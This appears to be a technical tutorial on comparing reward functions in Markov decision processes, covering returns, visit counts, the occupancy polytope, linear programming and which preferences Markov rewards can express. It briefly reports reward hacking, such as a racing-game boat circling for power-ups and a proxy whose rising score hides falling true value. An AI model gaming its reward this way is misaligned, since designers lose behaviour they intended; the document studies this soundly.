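# Comparing reward functions in Markov decision processes: policies, returns, equivalence and hackability

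## Markov decision processes, policies and returns

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward over time. The designer specifies the task by writing a reward function, the rule that assigns these numbers. A chess program, for instance, might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. Designers can write different reward functions for the same task, or write one that doesn't match the task they intended. Comparing reward functions means determining mathematically when two of them amount to the same instruction and when they conflict.

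Reading a reward function is a poor way to tell whether it expresses what its author wants. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, warn against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, since it might learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, describe a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. Both rewards look harmless as written, and the problem appears only in the behaviour that earns the most reward.

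Most practitioners therefore work by trial and error. They train an agent on a candidate reward function, watch what it does and change the numbers. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, studied how well people do this. Eleven practitioners, all with master's or doctoral degrees, tuned the eight weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, to match an expert's choices between pairs of video clips. Five of them saw the total reward that their weights gave each clip. The other six also saw a score for how closely the weights reproduced the expert's choices. Agents later trained on the finished weights touched down on the target pad in 20% of test landings for the group without the score and 63% for the group with it, though the sample is small and the error bars are wide. Even with the score, participants adjusted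 their weights 44 times on average. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) describes a further difficulty in applied work, where the person writing the reward function is often trying to capture a domain expert's preferences rather than their own.

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, call a reward function "human-aligned" if it adheres to a given preference ordering over trajectories, which are individual runs of behaviour. By this standard, a reward function is right if it ranks behaviour as its author would. The theory of reward comparison applies the same idea to policies, which are complete rules for behaving. This requires a precise model of the actions an agent can take and their consequences.

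### The parts of the model

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of sequential choice. Skalse and colleagues write it as a list of six parts, (S, A, T, I, R, γ):

- S is the set of states, the situations in which the agent can find itself.
- A is the set of actions open to it.
- T is the transition function. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.
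- I is the initial state distribution, which gives the probability of starting in each state.
- R is the reward function.
- γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number that sets how much later rewards count against earlier ones.

A standard teaching example of a Markov decision process is a robot that collects empty cans. Its state is its battery level, high or low. Its actions are to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or return to its base to recharge. If it searches on a low battery, the battery stays low with probability β. With probability 1 − β the battery runs out and someone rescues and recharges the robot, so the next state is high. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 for each rescue.

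"Markov" means that the next-state probabilities given by T depend only on the current state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this as a requirement on how the state is described, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. If the robot's battery wore out with age, "high" and "low" would no longer be enough, and the state would also have to include the battery's age.

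*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a paper on planning with inaccurate models of the world, calls an MDP without its reward function an environment. Skalse and colleagues write the same object as MDP∖R. Textbooks define the environment slightly more broadly, as everything outside the agent, including the source of the rewards. The narrower meaning is useful here because it lets us compare reward functions while holding the states, actions, transitions, starting distribution and discount factor fixed.

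### Rewards on transitions and rewards on actions

In its general form a reward function depends on the state, the action and the state that comes next, so it has the form R(s, a, s′). The robot's does: the same search on the same low battery brings in cans if the battery lasts and costs 3 if it does not. Within a fixed environment, though, one can average over the next states and keep a single number for each state and action:

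R(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) · R(s, a, s′), summing over all next states s′.

If β is 0.9 and a successful search brings in two cans on average, then searching on a low battery has a reward of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5. *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (He and Cevher, 2023) presents this averaging as an optional convenience. It doesn't affect comparisons between policies, because they are compared by their average total reward, which is the same whether the averaging is done early or late. The same applies to randomness in the reward itself. RL Theory's *Introductions*, the opening notes of a University of Alberta course, point out that one can ignore random rewards when defining the objective, as long as their average depends only on the current state and action.

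Averaging discards information, even though both versions give every policy the same expected return. On the day the robot's battery runs flat, the original reward is −3, but the averaged reward is still 1.5. The averaged table is also specific to one environment. A better battery would change β, and therefore R(low, search), but not the original R(s, a, s′). From here on, R(s, a) is the standard form, and a reward function is a table with one number for each state and action.

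### Trajectories, returns and discounting

A trajectory is one run through the process: a starting state, an action, a reward, the next state, and so on without end, s₀, a₀, r₀, s₁, a₁, r₁, … . Its return is the discounted sum of its rewards,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

When the discount factor γ is 0, only the first reward counts. As γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. Any γ below 1 keeps the discounted sum finite when the rewards are bounded. For example, a reward of 1 at every step gives a discounted sum of 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 when γ = 0.5 and 100 when γ = 0.99.

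Discounting also limits how much distant rewards can affect the return. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, those from step H onward contribute at most γ^H/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.5 and H = 10, this bound is about 0.002, so the first ten rewards determine the return almost completely. The effective horizon is the number of steps after which the remaining contribution falls below a chosen tolerance.

How to choose γ is not obvious. RL Theory says it can be chosen to match how far ahead the agent should look, but acknowledges that the discounted objective "may not faithfully capture the nature of a decision problem". It defends the objective mainly on the grounds that the mathematics is simple and many results carry over to other objectives. The choice of γ matters when comparing reward functions because the same reward table can order policies differently under a different γ, as the worked example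 below shows.

### Which policies are allowed

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest kind is a deterministic policy, which picks one fixed action in each state. A finite MDP has |A|^|S| deterministic policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| is the number of states. With two states and two actions, there are four.

A stationary stochastic policy gives each action a probability that depends only on the current state, and π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. The policy is deterministic if all these probabilities are 0 or 1. With two states and two actions, the probabilities of action 1 in the two states determine a stationary policy, so these policies fill a square with the four deterministic ones at its corners.

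A history-dependent policy can use everything that has happened so far, including earlier states and the agent's own earlier actions. For example, an agent in a long hallway that tosses a coin at every step to decide whether to go left or right follows a stationary policy, and it wanders aimlessly. If it instead tosses the coin only once and then keeps going the same way, its policy is history-dependent, because every step after the first depends on which way it went before. Papers differ in what they call "non-stationary". Skalse and colleagues use the word for policies that depend on the history, while *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses it only for policies whose probabilities change with the time step.

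The distinctions between kinds of policy matter little for finding an optimal policy, the usual purpose of reinforcement learning, because a finite MDP always has one with a short description. They matter a great deal for comparing reward functions, because two reward functions may rank every pair of deterministic policies the same way and still disagree about a pair of randomised ones. We therefore have to specify the set of policies when we say that two reward functions agree.

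### From returns to the value of a policy

A policy and an environment together fix the probability of every course that events might take, and so they fix the average return. The state value V(s) of a policy π is its expected return when it starts in state s. State values satisfy a consistency condition, the Bellman equation: the value of a state equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. For a deterministic policy that takes action a in state s, it reads

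V(s) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · V(s′), summing over s′.

With one such equation per state, finding the values is a matter of solving a small system of linear equations.

The policy value J(π) is the expected return when the starting state is drawn from I. It is the average of the state values, weighted by the probability of starting in each state: J(π) = Σ I(s) · V(s). One can also compute it from how often the policy takes each action in each state. J is preferred to V for comparing policies because it gives each policy a single number, so policies can always be ranked. Under V, one policy may be better from one starting state and worse from another.

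Throughout, the sets of states and actions are finite, so a reward function is a finite table. There are at least two actions, since otherwise only one policy exists and there is nothing to rank. Every state is reachable, meaning that some policy reaches it with positive probability, because rewards in an unreachable state cannot affect any policy's return. We also require γ to be strictly below 1, as *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* does. Skalse and colleagues allow γ to equal 1 in their definition, but their proofs use the sum 1/(1 − γ).

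### A two-state example

Skalse and colleagues illustrate their results with a small environment that has two states and two actions, each labelled 0 and 1. Action a always leads to state a, whatever the current state. The process starts in either state with probability 0.5, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. The four deterministic policies are π00, π01, π10 and π11, where πij takes action i in state 0 and action j in state 1. π10 always moves to the other state, and π01 always stays where it is. π00 goes to state 0 and stays there, and π11 does the same for state 1.

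Three reward functions will serve for comparison. With rows for states and columns for actions, they are R1 = [0, 3; 2, 1], R2 = [1, 2; 3, 0] and R3 = [0, 6; 2, 2]. R1 comes from the same paper as the environment. Spelled out, the rewards are:

| State and action | Effect | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| state 0, action 0 | stay in 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| state 0, action 1 | move to 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
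| state 1, action 0 | move to 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| state 1, action 1 | stay in 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Take π10 under R1. From state 0 it earns 3 and moves to state 1; from state 1 it earns 2 and moves to state 0. The Bellman equations are therefore

V(0) = 3 + 0.5 · V(1)
V(1) = 2 + 0.5 · V(0).

Substituting the second equation into the first gives V(0) = 3 + 1 + 0.25 · V(0), so 0.75 · V(0) = 4 and V(0) = 16/3. Then V(1) = 2 + 8/3 = 14/3. Each state is the starting state with probability 0.5, so J(π10) = 0.5 × 16/3 + 0.5 × 14/3 = 5.

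The other policies are easier to evaluate because each settles in one state. Under R1, π11 earns 1 at every step once it is in state 1, so its return from there is 2. From state 0, it first earns 3 and then half of that 2, so its return is 4. The average of the two returns is 3. The same calculation gives the rest of the table.

| Reward function | J(π00) | J(π01) | J(π11) | J(π10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
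| R1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| R2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| R3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 8 |

These values depend on the environment as well as the rewards. Under R1, π00 and π01 tie at 1 only because γ is 0.5. At γ = 0.9, the rewards of 1 that π01 keeps collecting in state 1 are discounted less, so its value rises to 5, while π00 stays at 1. At γ = 0, π00 is worth 1 and π01 is worth 0.5. The values also depend on the starting distribution. Suppose the reward is 1 for staying put and 0 for moving, again with γ = 0.5. From state 0, π00 is worth 2 and π11 is worth 1, and from state 1 these values are swapped. The two policies therefore tie only if the starting distribution is uniform.

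Mixing action probabilities differs from mixing policies. If the agent tosses a fair coin at every step to choose its action, its expected reward under R1 is 1.5 per step in either state, so the policy's value is 1.5 × 2 = 3. If it instead draws one of the four deterministic policies at random before the start and keeps to it, the value is the average of 1, 1, 3 and 5, which is 2.5. A stationary policy produces the first behaviour, but the second belongs with the history-dependent policies because it requires memory of what came before.

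### Policy orderings, true rewards and proxy rewards

The policy ordering of a reward function is the ranking of policies by their value J. On the four deterministic policies the orderings are:

- R1: π00 = π01 < π11 < π10
- R2: π01 = π11 < π00 < π10
- R3: π00 < π01 < π11 < π10

The ordering omits the sizes of the values. π10 has value 5 under R1 and 8 under R3, but this does not make it a better policy under R3, because the two scales are unrelated. Differences in order are still meaningful. R1 ties π00 and π01 but R3 does not, and R1 and R2 rank π00 and π11 in opposite order.

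Using the ordering of policies by value to represent what a designer wants assumes that the designer prefers policies with higher value. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* makes this assumption explicit. Since value is the average return, a policy that always returns 5 counts as equally good as one that returns 0 or 10 with equal probability. A designer who cares about the risk of getting 0 would have to express that in the rewards, which may not be possible.

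On this assumption, the true reward function is the one whose ordering expresses what the designer wants, and the proxy reward function is the one that training optimises. The designer may have written the proxy by hand, or an algorithm may have learned it from human judgements as an approximation of the true reward function. Outside of examples, nobody has the true reward function written down. If they did, they could train on it. This is why Muslimani and colleagues chose a score that needs only an expert's preferences between trajectories. Theorists use the true reward function to state what would have to hold for a proxy to be safe.

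Skalse and colleagues compare entire orderings of policies because they don't assume that an optimiser always finds the best policy. Such an optimiser would choose π10 under R1, R2 or R3, since all three place it first. They assume only that optimisation tends toward policies with higher proxy reward, with no guarantee about which policies it passes through or where it stops. They defend this assumption on the ground that deep reinforcement learning is poorly understood and often gives suboptimal results, but they grant that it is conservative.

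Let R1 be the true reward function and R2 the proxy, and suppose that training moves from π11 to π00 and then to π10. The proxy value rises from 1 to 3 to 5, while the true value falls from 3 to 1 before rising to 5. A designer watching only the proxy would see steady improvement, but if training stopped at π00, the final policy would be worse than the initial one under R1.

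## How visit counts make expected return linear in the reward

Finding the policy values for R1, R2 and R3 took a separate calculation for each policy under each reward function. Much of that work was repeated, because how often a policy such as π10 visits each state doesn't depend on the rewards. These visit counts can be calculated once for each policy and reused for every reward function.

### Counting visits

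The visit count F(π)(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that policy π takes action a in state s:

F(π)(s, a) = Σ γ^t · P(s_t = s, a_t = a), summing over the time steps t = 0, 1, 2, …

A visit at time t counts as γᵗ, the same weight that the return puts on the reward at time t. F(π) on its own stands for the whole list of |S| × |A| numbers.

In the two-state example, π00 is in either state with probability 0.5 at time 0 and takes action 0, which adds 0.5 to each of the counts for (0,0) and (1,0). From time 1 onward it is always in state 0 and takes action 0, which adds 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1 to the count for (0,0). The counts are therefore 1.5 for (0,0), 0.5 for (1,0), and 0 for the two pairs that involve action 1. The same calculation gives the counts for the other policies.

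| Policy | (0,0): stay in 0 | (0,1): move to 1 | (1,0): move to 0 | (1,1): stay in 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π00 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| π01 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| π11 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| π10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 2, because the weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ). Dividing the counts by this total gives the occupancy measure, a probability distribution over pairs of states and actions. For π00 it is (0.75, 0, 0.25, 0). Cevher (2025) defines the occupancy measure this way, but RL Theory's *The Fundamental Theorem* uses the name for the undivided counts. The choice never affects a policy ordering, because the two definitions differ only by a constant factor. A probability distribution is convenient for measuring how far one policy's behaviour is from another's, as some proposals for limiting reward hacking do.

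### From counts to value

The value of a policy is the sum of its visit counts, each multiplied by the corresponding reward:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(π)(s, a), summing over all states and actions.

The usual shorthand is J(π) = ⟨R, F(π)⟩, where the angle brackets mean "multiply entry by entry and add". The proof in RL Theory takes four steps.

1. By definition, J(π) is the expectation of Σ γ^t · R(s_t, a_t).
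2. At each time step exactly one pair (s, a) occurs. One can therefore write R(s_t, a_t) as a sum over all pairs of R(s, a) times an indicator, which is 1 if the pair occurs at time t and 0 otherwise.
3. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so the expectation can move inside, next to the indicators. For the infinite sum over time this needs a theorem about limits (dominated convergence), which applies because the rewards are bounded and γ is below 1.
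4. The expectation of an indicator is the probability of the event. What multiplies R(s, a) is now Σ γ^t · P(s_t = s, a_t = a), which is F(π)(s, a).

The policy π10 has visit counts (0, 1, 1, 0), so its value is R(0,1) + R(1,0). That is 3 + 2 = 5 under R1 and 6 + 2 = 8 under R3, which matches the Bellman equations.

For a fixed policy, J is linear in the reward function. Doubling every reward doubles the value, and adding two reward tables adds the values. The formula also turns a comparison between two policies into a single inequality in the rewards. The counts of π11 minus those of π00 are (−1.5, 0.5, −0.5, 1.5), so π11 has the higher value exactly when

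R(0,1) + 3 · R(1,1) > 3 · R(0,0) + R(1,0).

Under R1 this reads 6 > 2, which is true. Under R2 it reads 2 > 6, which is false, and π00 ranks higher.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* points out that J, although linear in the reward, is not linear in the transition probabilities, because a change to T changes the visit counts. Proofs about reward functions therefore don't automatically carry over to errors in an agent's model of the world.

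### Which counts are achievable

Most lists of four non-negative numbers are not the visit counts of any policy. An agent can act in a state only as often as it arrives there, which gives one equation, called a flow constraint, for each state s:

Σ F(s, a) = I(s) + γ · Σ T(s | s′, a′) · F(s′, a′).

The sum on the left runs over the actions a and gives the total visits to s. On the right are the two ways of getting there: starting in s, or arriving from some state s′ after an action a′. An arrival comes one step later than the visit that led to it, hence the factor γ. In the two-state example the constraints are

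F(0,0) + F(0,1) = 0.5 + 0.5 · (F(0,0) + F(1,0))
F(1,0) + F(1,1) = 0.5 + 0.5 · (F(0,1) + F(1,1)).

Summing the flow constraints over all states shows that the visit counts must total 1/(1 − γ), so this condition doesn't need a separate equation.

Flow constraints and non-negativity are also sufficient, a classical result that Müller and Montúfar (2021), in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*, restate in explicit form. Given any list F that satisfies them, one can read off a policy by dividing each count by the total for its state:

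π(a | s) = F(s, a) / Σ F(s, a′), summing over the actions a′.

If the total for a state is 0, the policy never reaches that state and can take any action there. The resulting policy has the counts F, because the flow constraints have only one solution once the action probabilities are fixed.

The achievable visit counts form a polytope, the general version of a polygon, because they make up a bounded region defined by finitely many linear equations and inequalities. Each list of visit counts has |S| × |A| entries, and the flow constraints are |S| independent equations, so the polytope has |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. A policy has the same number of freely chosen action probabilities, since the probabilities in each state must sum to 1.

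The corners of the polytope are the visit counts of deterministic policies. If a policy randomises between two actions in a state it visits, shifting a little probability between them in either direction gives two new policies that differ from it only in that state. Müller and Montúfar show that when two policies differ in only one state, blending their action probabilities moves the counts along a straight line. The original policy's counts therefore lie strictly between those of the two new policies, so they cannot be a corner. Conversely, the counts of every deterministic policy are a corner, although two such policies share one if they differ only in states that neither visits.

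### Drawing the two-state example

With two states and two actions the polytope has 2 × (2 − 1) = 2 dimensions, so the four lists of counts lie in one plane and can be drawn on paper. Put π01, the policy that always stays, at the origin. Let x be twice the count for moving to state 0 and y twice the count for moving to state 1. The four policies are then at

- π01: (0, 0)
- π00: (1, 0)
- π11: (0, 1)
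- π10: (2, 2).

They are the corners of a kite-shaped quadrilateral. Each side consists of policies that never take one particular action in one particular state. Along the bottom side, from π01 to π00, the agent never leaves state 0. Along the side from π00 to π10, it never stays in state 1. Policies that take every action with positive probability fill the inside.

A reward function assigns a value to every point of this quadrilateral, and the value changes at a constant rate in any given direction.

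| Reward function | Value at the point (x, y) | Direction of steepest increase |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1 + 2y | straight up |
| R2 | 1 + 2x | to the right |
| R3 | 2 − x + 4y | up and slightly to the left |

The policy ordering is the order in which a straight line perpendicular to the direction of increase meets the corners as it slides across the quadrilateral. For R1 the line is horizontal and meets π01 and π00 together, then π11, then π10. For R3 the line is slightly tilted, so it meets π00 just before π01, breaking the tie. For R2 the line is vertical and meets π11 before π00, the reverse of their order under R1.

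Only the order in which the line meets the policies matters. Distances and angles in the drawing, including the right angle between R1 and R2, depend on the choice of coordinates.

### Solving a Markov decision process by linear programming

If value is linear in the counts and the achievable counts form a polytope, then finding the best policy is a linear program: maximise Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a) subject to the flow constraints and F(s, a) ≥ 0. A linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at some corner, and each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy, so a finite MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy. In the drawing, all three sliding lines meet π10 last.

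The program, which textbooks call the dual linear program, has |S| × |A| unknowns and, by Cevher's count, |S| + |S| × |A| constraints. For 20 states and 4 actions, that is 80 unknowns and 100 constraints. Checking every deterministic policy would take about a trillion evaluations. The corresponding primal program has one unknown V(s) per state and minimises Σ I(s) · V(s), subject to V(s) being at least R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) for every state and action. Under R1, the primal gives V(0) = 16/3 and V(1) = 14/3, which are the state values of π10, and both programs have an optimal value of 5.

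These ideas are much older than the study of reward hacking. Müller and Montúfar trace the linear program to Manne and De Ghellinck in 1960 and d'Epenoux in 1963, and the description of the corners to Derman in 1970. They point to Kallenberg and to Martin Puterman's textbook *Markov Decision Processes* for the dual program. Much of the later interest came from problems with several objectives. Eitan Altman's 1999 book on constrained Markov decision processes, according to its publisher, Routledge, is about a single controller with goals such as keeping delays short and throughput high. Visit counts suit such problems because every objective is a linear function of the same counts, so a limit on any objective is another linear constraint.

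Altman and Shwartz (1991), in *Markov Decision Problems and State-Action Frequencies*, extended the analysis to countably infinite sets of states, with long-run averages in place of discounted sums. In this setting, weighting costs by frequencies can give the wrong average cost. In one of their counterexamples, a process moves from state 0 to 1 to 2 and so on forever, at a cost of 1 per step. The long-run fraction of time in any particular state is 0, so the frequency-weighted cost is 0, although the average cost is 1. This cannot happen with finitely many states, or with discounting, where the counts always add up to 1/(1 − γ). Under suitable conditions, Altman and Shwartz show that the set of frequencies is still compact and convex, and that its corners (extreme points) come from deterministic policies. Piunovskiy and Zhang, in *Extreme Occupation Measures in Markov Decision Processes with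 an Absorbing State*, prove a similar result about the corners for much more general state spaces.

### What is not linear

Visit counts are not linear in the action probabilities that training algorithms adjust. The count for a state-action pair is the number of visits to the state times the probability of taking the action there, and the number of visits depends on the action probabilities in all states.

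In the example, let p be the probability of moving when in state 0 and q the probability of moving when in state 1. Solving the flow constraints gives (1 + 2q)/(1 + p + q) visits to state 0 and (1 + 2p)/(1 + p + q) visits to state 1. Under R1 the value is therefore

J = (1 + 5p + q + 8pq) / (1 + p + q).

Setting p and q to 0 or 1 returns the four values in the table for R1.

J is always a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a short proof. The Bellman equations are a system of linear equations for the state values, and their coefficients are linear in the action probabilities. Cramer's rule, a formula for solving such systems, expresses each state value as a ratio of two determinants, and determinants are polynomials in their entries. Müller and Montúfar add that the degree of the polynomials is at most the number of states in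 which the action probabilities vary. In this example there are two such states, hence the term 8pq.

Even when the policy varies in only one state, so that the visit counts move along a straight line, they don't move at a constant rate. From π01 to π11, p rises from 0 to 1 while q stays at 0. At p = 0.5, the counts are already two thirds of the way along that side of the quadrilateral. The value under R1 is 7/3 there, whereas it would be 2 if it were linear in p.

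Müller and Montúfar note that, despite the curvature, a straight line in the polytope connects any policy to an optimal corner, and the value never falls along that line. This property can fail when the agent sees its state only partly. Their extreme case is a "blind controller", which cannot tell the states apart and must use the same action probabilities in all of them. In the two-state example, its policies lie on a curve from π00 to π11. Under R1 the ends of the curve have values 1 and 3, but a blind agent that chooses action 1 with probability 0.75 gets 3.25. The best blind policy is therefore random, although an agent that sees the state never needs to randomise.

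### Tossing a coin once or at every step

The two states here can be seen as the ends of a very short version of the hallway that Skalse and colleagues use to distinguish mixing policies from mixing actions. Then π00 is "always go left" and π11 is "always go right", and the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between them either once (mixing policies) or at every step (mixing actions).

| Coin | Position in the drawing | J under R1 | J under R2 | J under R3 |
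|---|---|---|---|---|
| tossed once | (0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 2 | 3.5 |
| tossed every step | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 5 |

Tossing a coin once to choose between π00 and π11 averages their visit counts, so the resulting value is the average of theirs under any reward function. If the agent instead tosses the coin at every step, it averages their action probabilities. It then keeps moving from one end to the other, and in this example the rewards for moving are high.

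Tossing once takes memory, but a stationary policy can also have the midpoint as its visit counts. Averaging the counts of π00 and π11 gives (0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.75), and dividing each count by the total for its state gives a policy that stays where it is with probability 0.75 and moves with probability 0.25. RL Theory states the general theorem that for any policy, however much of the past it uses, some stationary policy has the same visit counts, and the same division gives that stationary policy. Policies with memory therefore add no points to the polytope and can't reach any value that a stationary policy can't.

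The theorem covers many procedures that people use in practice. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) includes ensembles of policies and policies that change during use among its examples of history-dependent behaviour. Laroche and Tachet Des Combes (2023) write that textbooks have reported the equivalence for finite and countable spaces for decades. Their paper, *On the Occupancy Measure of Non-Markovian Policies in Continuous MDPs*, addresses continuous spaces.

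Policies with equal visit counts can behave differently. The agent that tosses once never changes ends after its first move, while its stationary counterpart changes ends about every fourth step. The match in counts also depends on the starting distribution. If the process always starts in state 0, the agent that tosses once has an expected return of 2 under R1, the average of 0 and 4, but the stationary policy has only 5/3. The stationary policy's expected return from state 1 is 7/3, so both policies average 2 over the uniform start. Since visit counts record only averages, they determine expected return but not how much the return varies from run to run.

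### Open sets of policies

Some results on comparing reward functions depend on whether the set of policies contains an "open" subset. A set of policies is open if every policy in it stays in the set under any small enough change to its action probabilities that keeps each state's probabilities adding up to 1. How small the change must be can differ from policy to policy.

In the two-state example, a policy is a point (p, q) in a square. The inside of the square is an open set, and so is the inside of any small disc within it. The four deterministic policies do not form an open set, because any small change to one of them gives a policy outside the set. The blind controller's policies don't either, because they lie on a line and a small change to p or q can move a policy off it. The full square with its edges isn't open, because p cannot fall below 0, but it contains open sets, which is enough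 for the theorems. Every policy in an open set takes every action with positive probability.

Skalse and colleagues state as a lemma that if a set of policies is open, the set of their visit counts is also open within the |S|(|A| − 1)-dimensional space allowed by the flow constraints. The map from policies to visit counts is a homeomorphism, meaning that it pairs them one to one and that small changes in either correspond to small changes in the other.

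The map from policies to visit counts is continuous because the counts are ratios of polynomials whose denominators are never 0. A policy that takes every action with positive probability reaches every state, so every state's total count is positive. Dividing each action's count by its state's total recovers the policy, and this division is also continuous. The fully random policies therefore match the inside of the polytope continuously in both directions, so open sets map to open sets.

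One-to-one matching between policies and visit counts can fail when a policy never visits some state. If the process always started in state 0, π00 and π01 would both stay there forever, with identical counts (2, 0, 0, 0), and the quadrilateral would shrink to a triangle. With the uniform start, every policy visits both states, so no two policies have the same counts.

The lemma guarantees that near any fully random policy, every small move in the drawing corresponds to an actual policy. The policy that tosses a fair coin at every step is at (1, 1). Setting p to about 0.61 and q to about 0.41 moves it slightly up and to the left, to (0.9, 1.1). This raises the value under R1 from 3 to 3.2 and lowers the value under R2 from 3 to 2.8. The theorem that rules out useful unhackable proxies once randomised policies are allowed depends on this freedom to move in every direction.

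## Which preferences a reward function can express

Comparing a proxy with the true reward function assumes that a true reward function exists. Designers start from wishes about behaviour, and no reward table can express some of those wishes. In the two-state example, suppose the designer wants the agent to go to the same state from either start and stay there, but doesn't mind which state it is. Then π00 and π11 are acceptable. π01 is unacceptable because it stays wherever it starts, and π10 is unacceptable because it never settles. No choice of four rewards gives both acceptable policies a higher value than both of the others.

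Reinforcement learning usually assumes that this problem can be avoided. Richard Sutton stated the assumption in 2004 as the reward hypothesis, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number the agent receives. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, treat this as an informal claim and work out which preferences it holds for. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already tested the hypothesis on specific kinds of task. "Markov" here means that the reward depends only on the latest step, as R(s, a) does.

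### Four kinds of task

What counts as expressing a task depends on how much the designer wants to specify. There are four natural options.

- One optimal policy. The reward function must give this policy the highest value.
- A set of acceptable policies, which Abel and colleagues define as any non-empty set of deterministic policies. In the strict version, all acceptable policies must tie for the highest value. In the looser version, their values may differ as long as each beats every unacceptable policy.
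- A ranking of policies. The values must agree with every comparison in the ranking, which may leave some pairs open.
- A ranking of trajectories of some fixed length. Here the discounted returns must agree with the ranking.

A reward function can easily express a single optimal policy if that policy is deterministic. It gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent does what the policy would do, and 0 otherwise. For π01, this means rewarding the agent for staying put, which gives π01 a value of 2, π00 and π11 a value of 1.5, and π10 a value of 0. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call the problem "rather trivial" under this definition and study rankings instead, because training often doesn't reach the optimum.

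For the other three kinds of task, Abel and colleagues prove that some environments contain tasks that no Markov reward function can express. In the two-state example, we can count these tasks using the drawing of visit counts.

| Task, for the four deterministic policies | Number of tasks | Number expressible |
|---|---|---|
| one policy as the only optimum | 4 | 4 |
| acceptable set, looser version | 15 | 13 |
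| acceptable set, strict version | 15 | 9 |
| ranking without ties | 24 | 12 |

In the looser version, a set is expressible if a straight line can separate it from the remaining policies. Only the two pairs of opposite corners, {π00, π11} and {π01, π10}, cannot be separated this way. The strict version also excludes the four sets of three policies, because a linear function that takes the same value at three corners of the quadrilateral is constant, so the fourth policy ties too. Rotating the direction of increase through a full circle produces only 12 different rankings of the policies.

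Reward functions cannot express some rankings of trajectories, for a similar reason. In one example from Abel and colleagues, the agent chooses between two actions in each of two states, and a trajectory is good if the two chosen actions differ. The return of a trajectory with actions a and b is R(s₀, a) + γR(s₁, b). The returns of the two good trajectories therefore add up to the same total as those of the two bad ones, so the good trajectories cannot both have higher returns than both bad ones.

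### Why opposite corners fail

The visit counts of the four policies satisfy an equation that carries over to their values under every reward function:

J(π10) = 2J(π00) + 2J(π11) − 3J(π01).

Moving the last term to the left gives J(π10) + 3J(π01) = 2J(π00) + 2J(π11). Each side is a sum of four values. If π00 and π11 both had a higher J than π01 and π10, the right side would be larger than the left, which contradicts the equation. In the drawing, each pair lies at opposite corners, and the two diagonals cross.

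The equation rules out other rankings too. If π01 is worse than both π00 and π11, then π10 must be better than both. No reward function can therefore express a ranking that places staying put last and constant movement second to last, even though the top two policies are the same acceptable pair as before. The ranking π01, π00, π10, π11, from worst to best, is also impossible to express.

A reward function still can't express the acceptable pair if we change the discount factor or the transition probabilities. If a policy is not optimal, changing its action in some single state gives a policy that is at least as good from every state and better from some. Suppose π00 is optimal and π11 is not. A single change to π11 gives π01 or π10, so one of these unacceptable policies is at least as good as π11. If π00 and π11 are both optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, and all four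 policies tie. Abel and colleagues give "always move in the same direction" on a grid as a larger task of the same kind. Its four acceptable policies differ from one another in every square.

### Deciding whether a reward function exists

The same fact about single changes leads to an efficient algorithm. Given a set of acceptable policies, Abel and colleagues list its "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state. They compute the visit counts of both groups and solve a linear program with the rewards as unknowns. The program maximizes a margin ε, subject to all acceptable policies having equal value and beating every fringe policy by at least ε. If the largest ε is positive, the solution is a suitable reward function; otherwise, none exists.

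Checking the fringe is enough because a path of single improvements leads from any unacceptable policy to an optimal one. The constraints ensure that the optimal policies are acceptable, so the path must pass through a fringe policy, which every acceptable policy beats. In the two-state example, the fringe of {π00, π11} is {π01, π10}. If the acceptable policies both have value v, the equation gives 4v = J(π10) + 3J(π01), which is at most 4v − 4ε, so ε cannot be positive.

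Similar linear programs handle rankings of policies and of trajectories. They run in time polynomial in the length of the task description, but a full ranking of the deterministic policies has |A|^|S| entries. The algorithm also requires that rewards can be any real numbers. Abel and colleagues show that if only finitely many reward values are allowed, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

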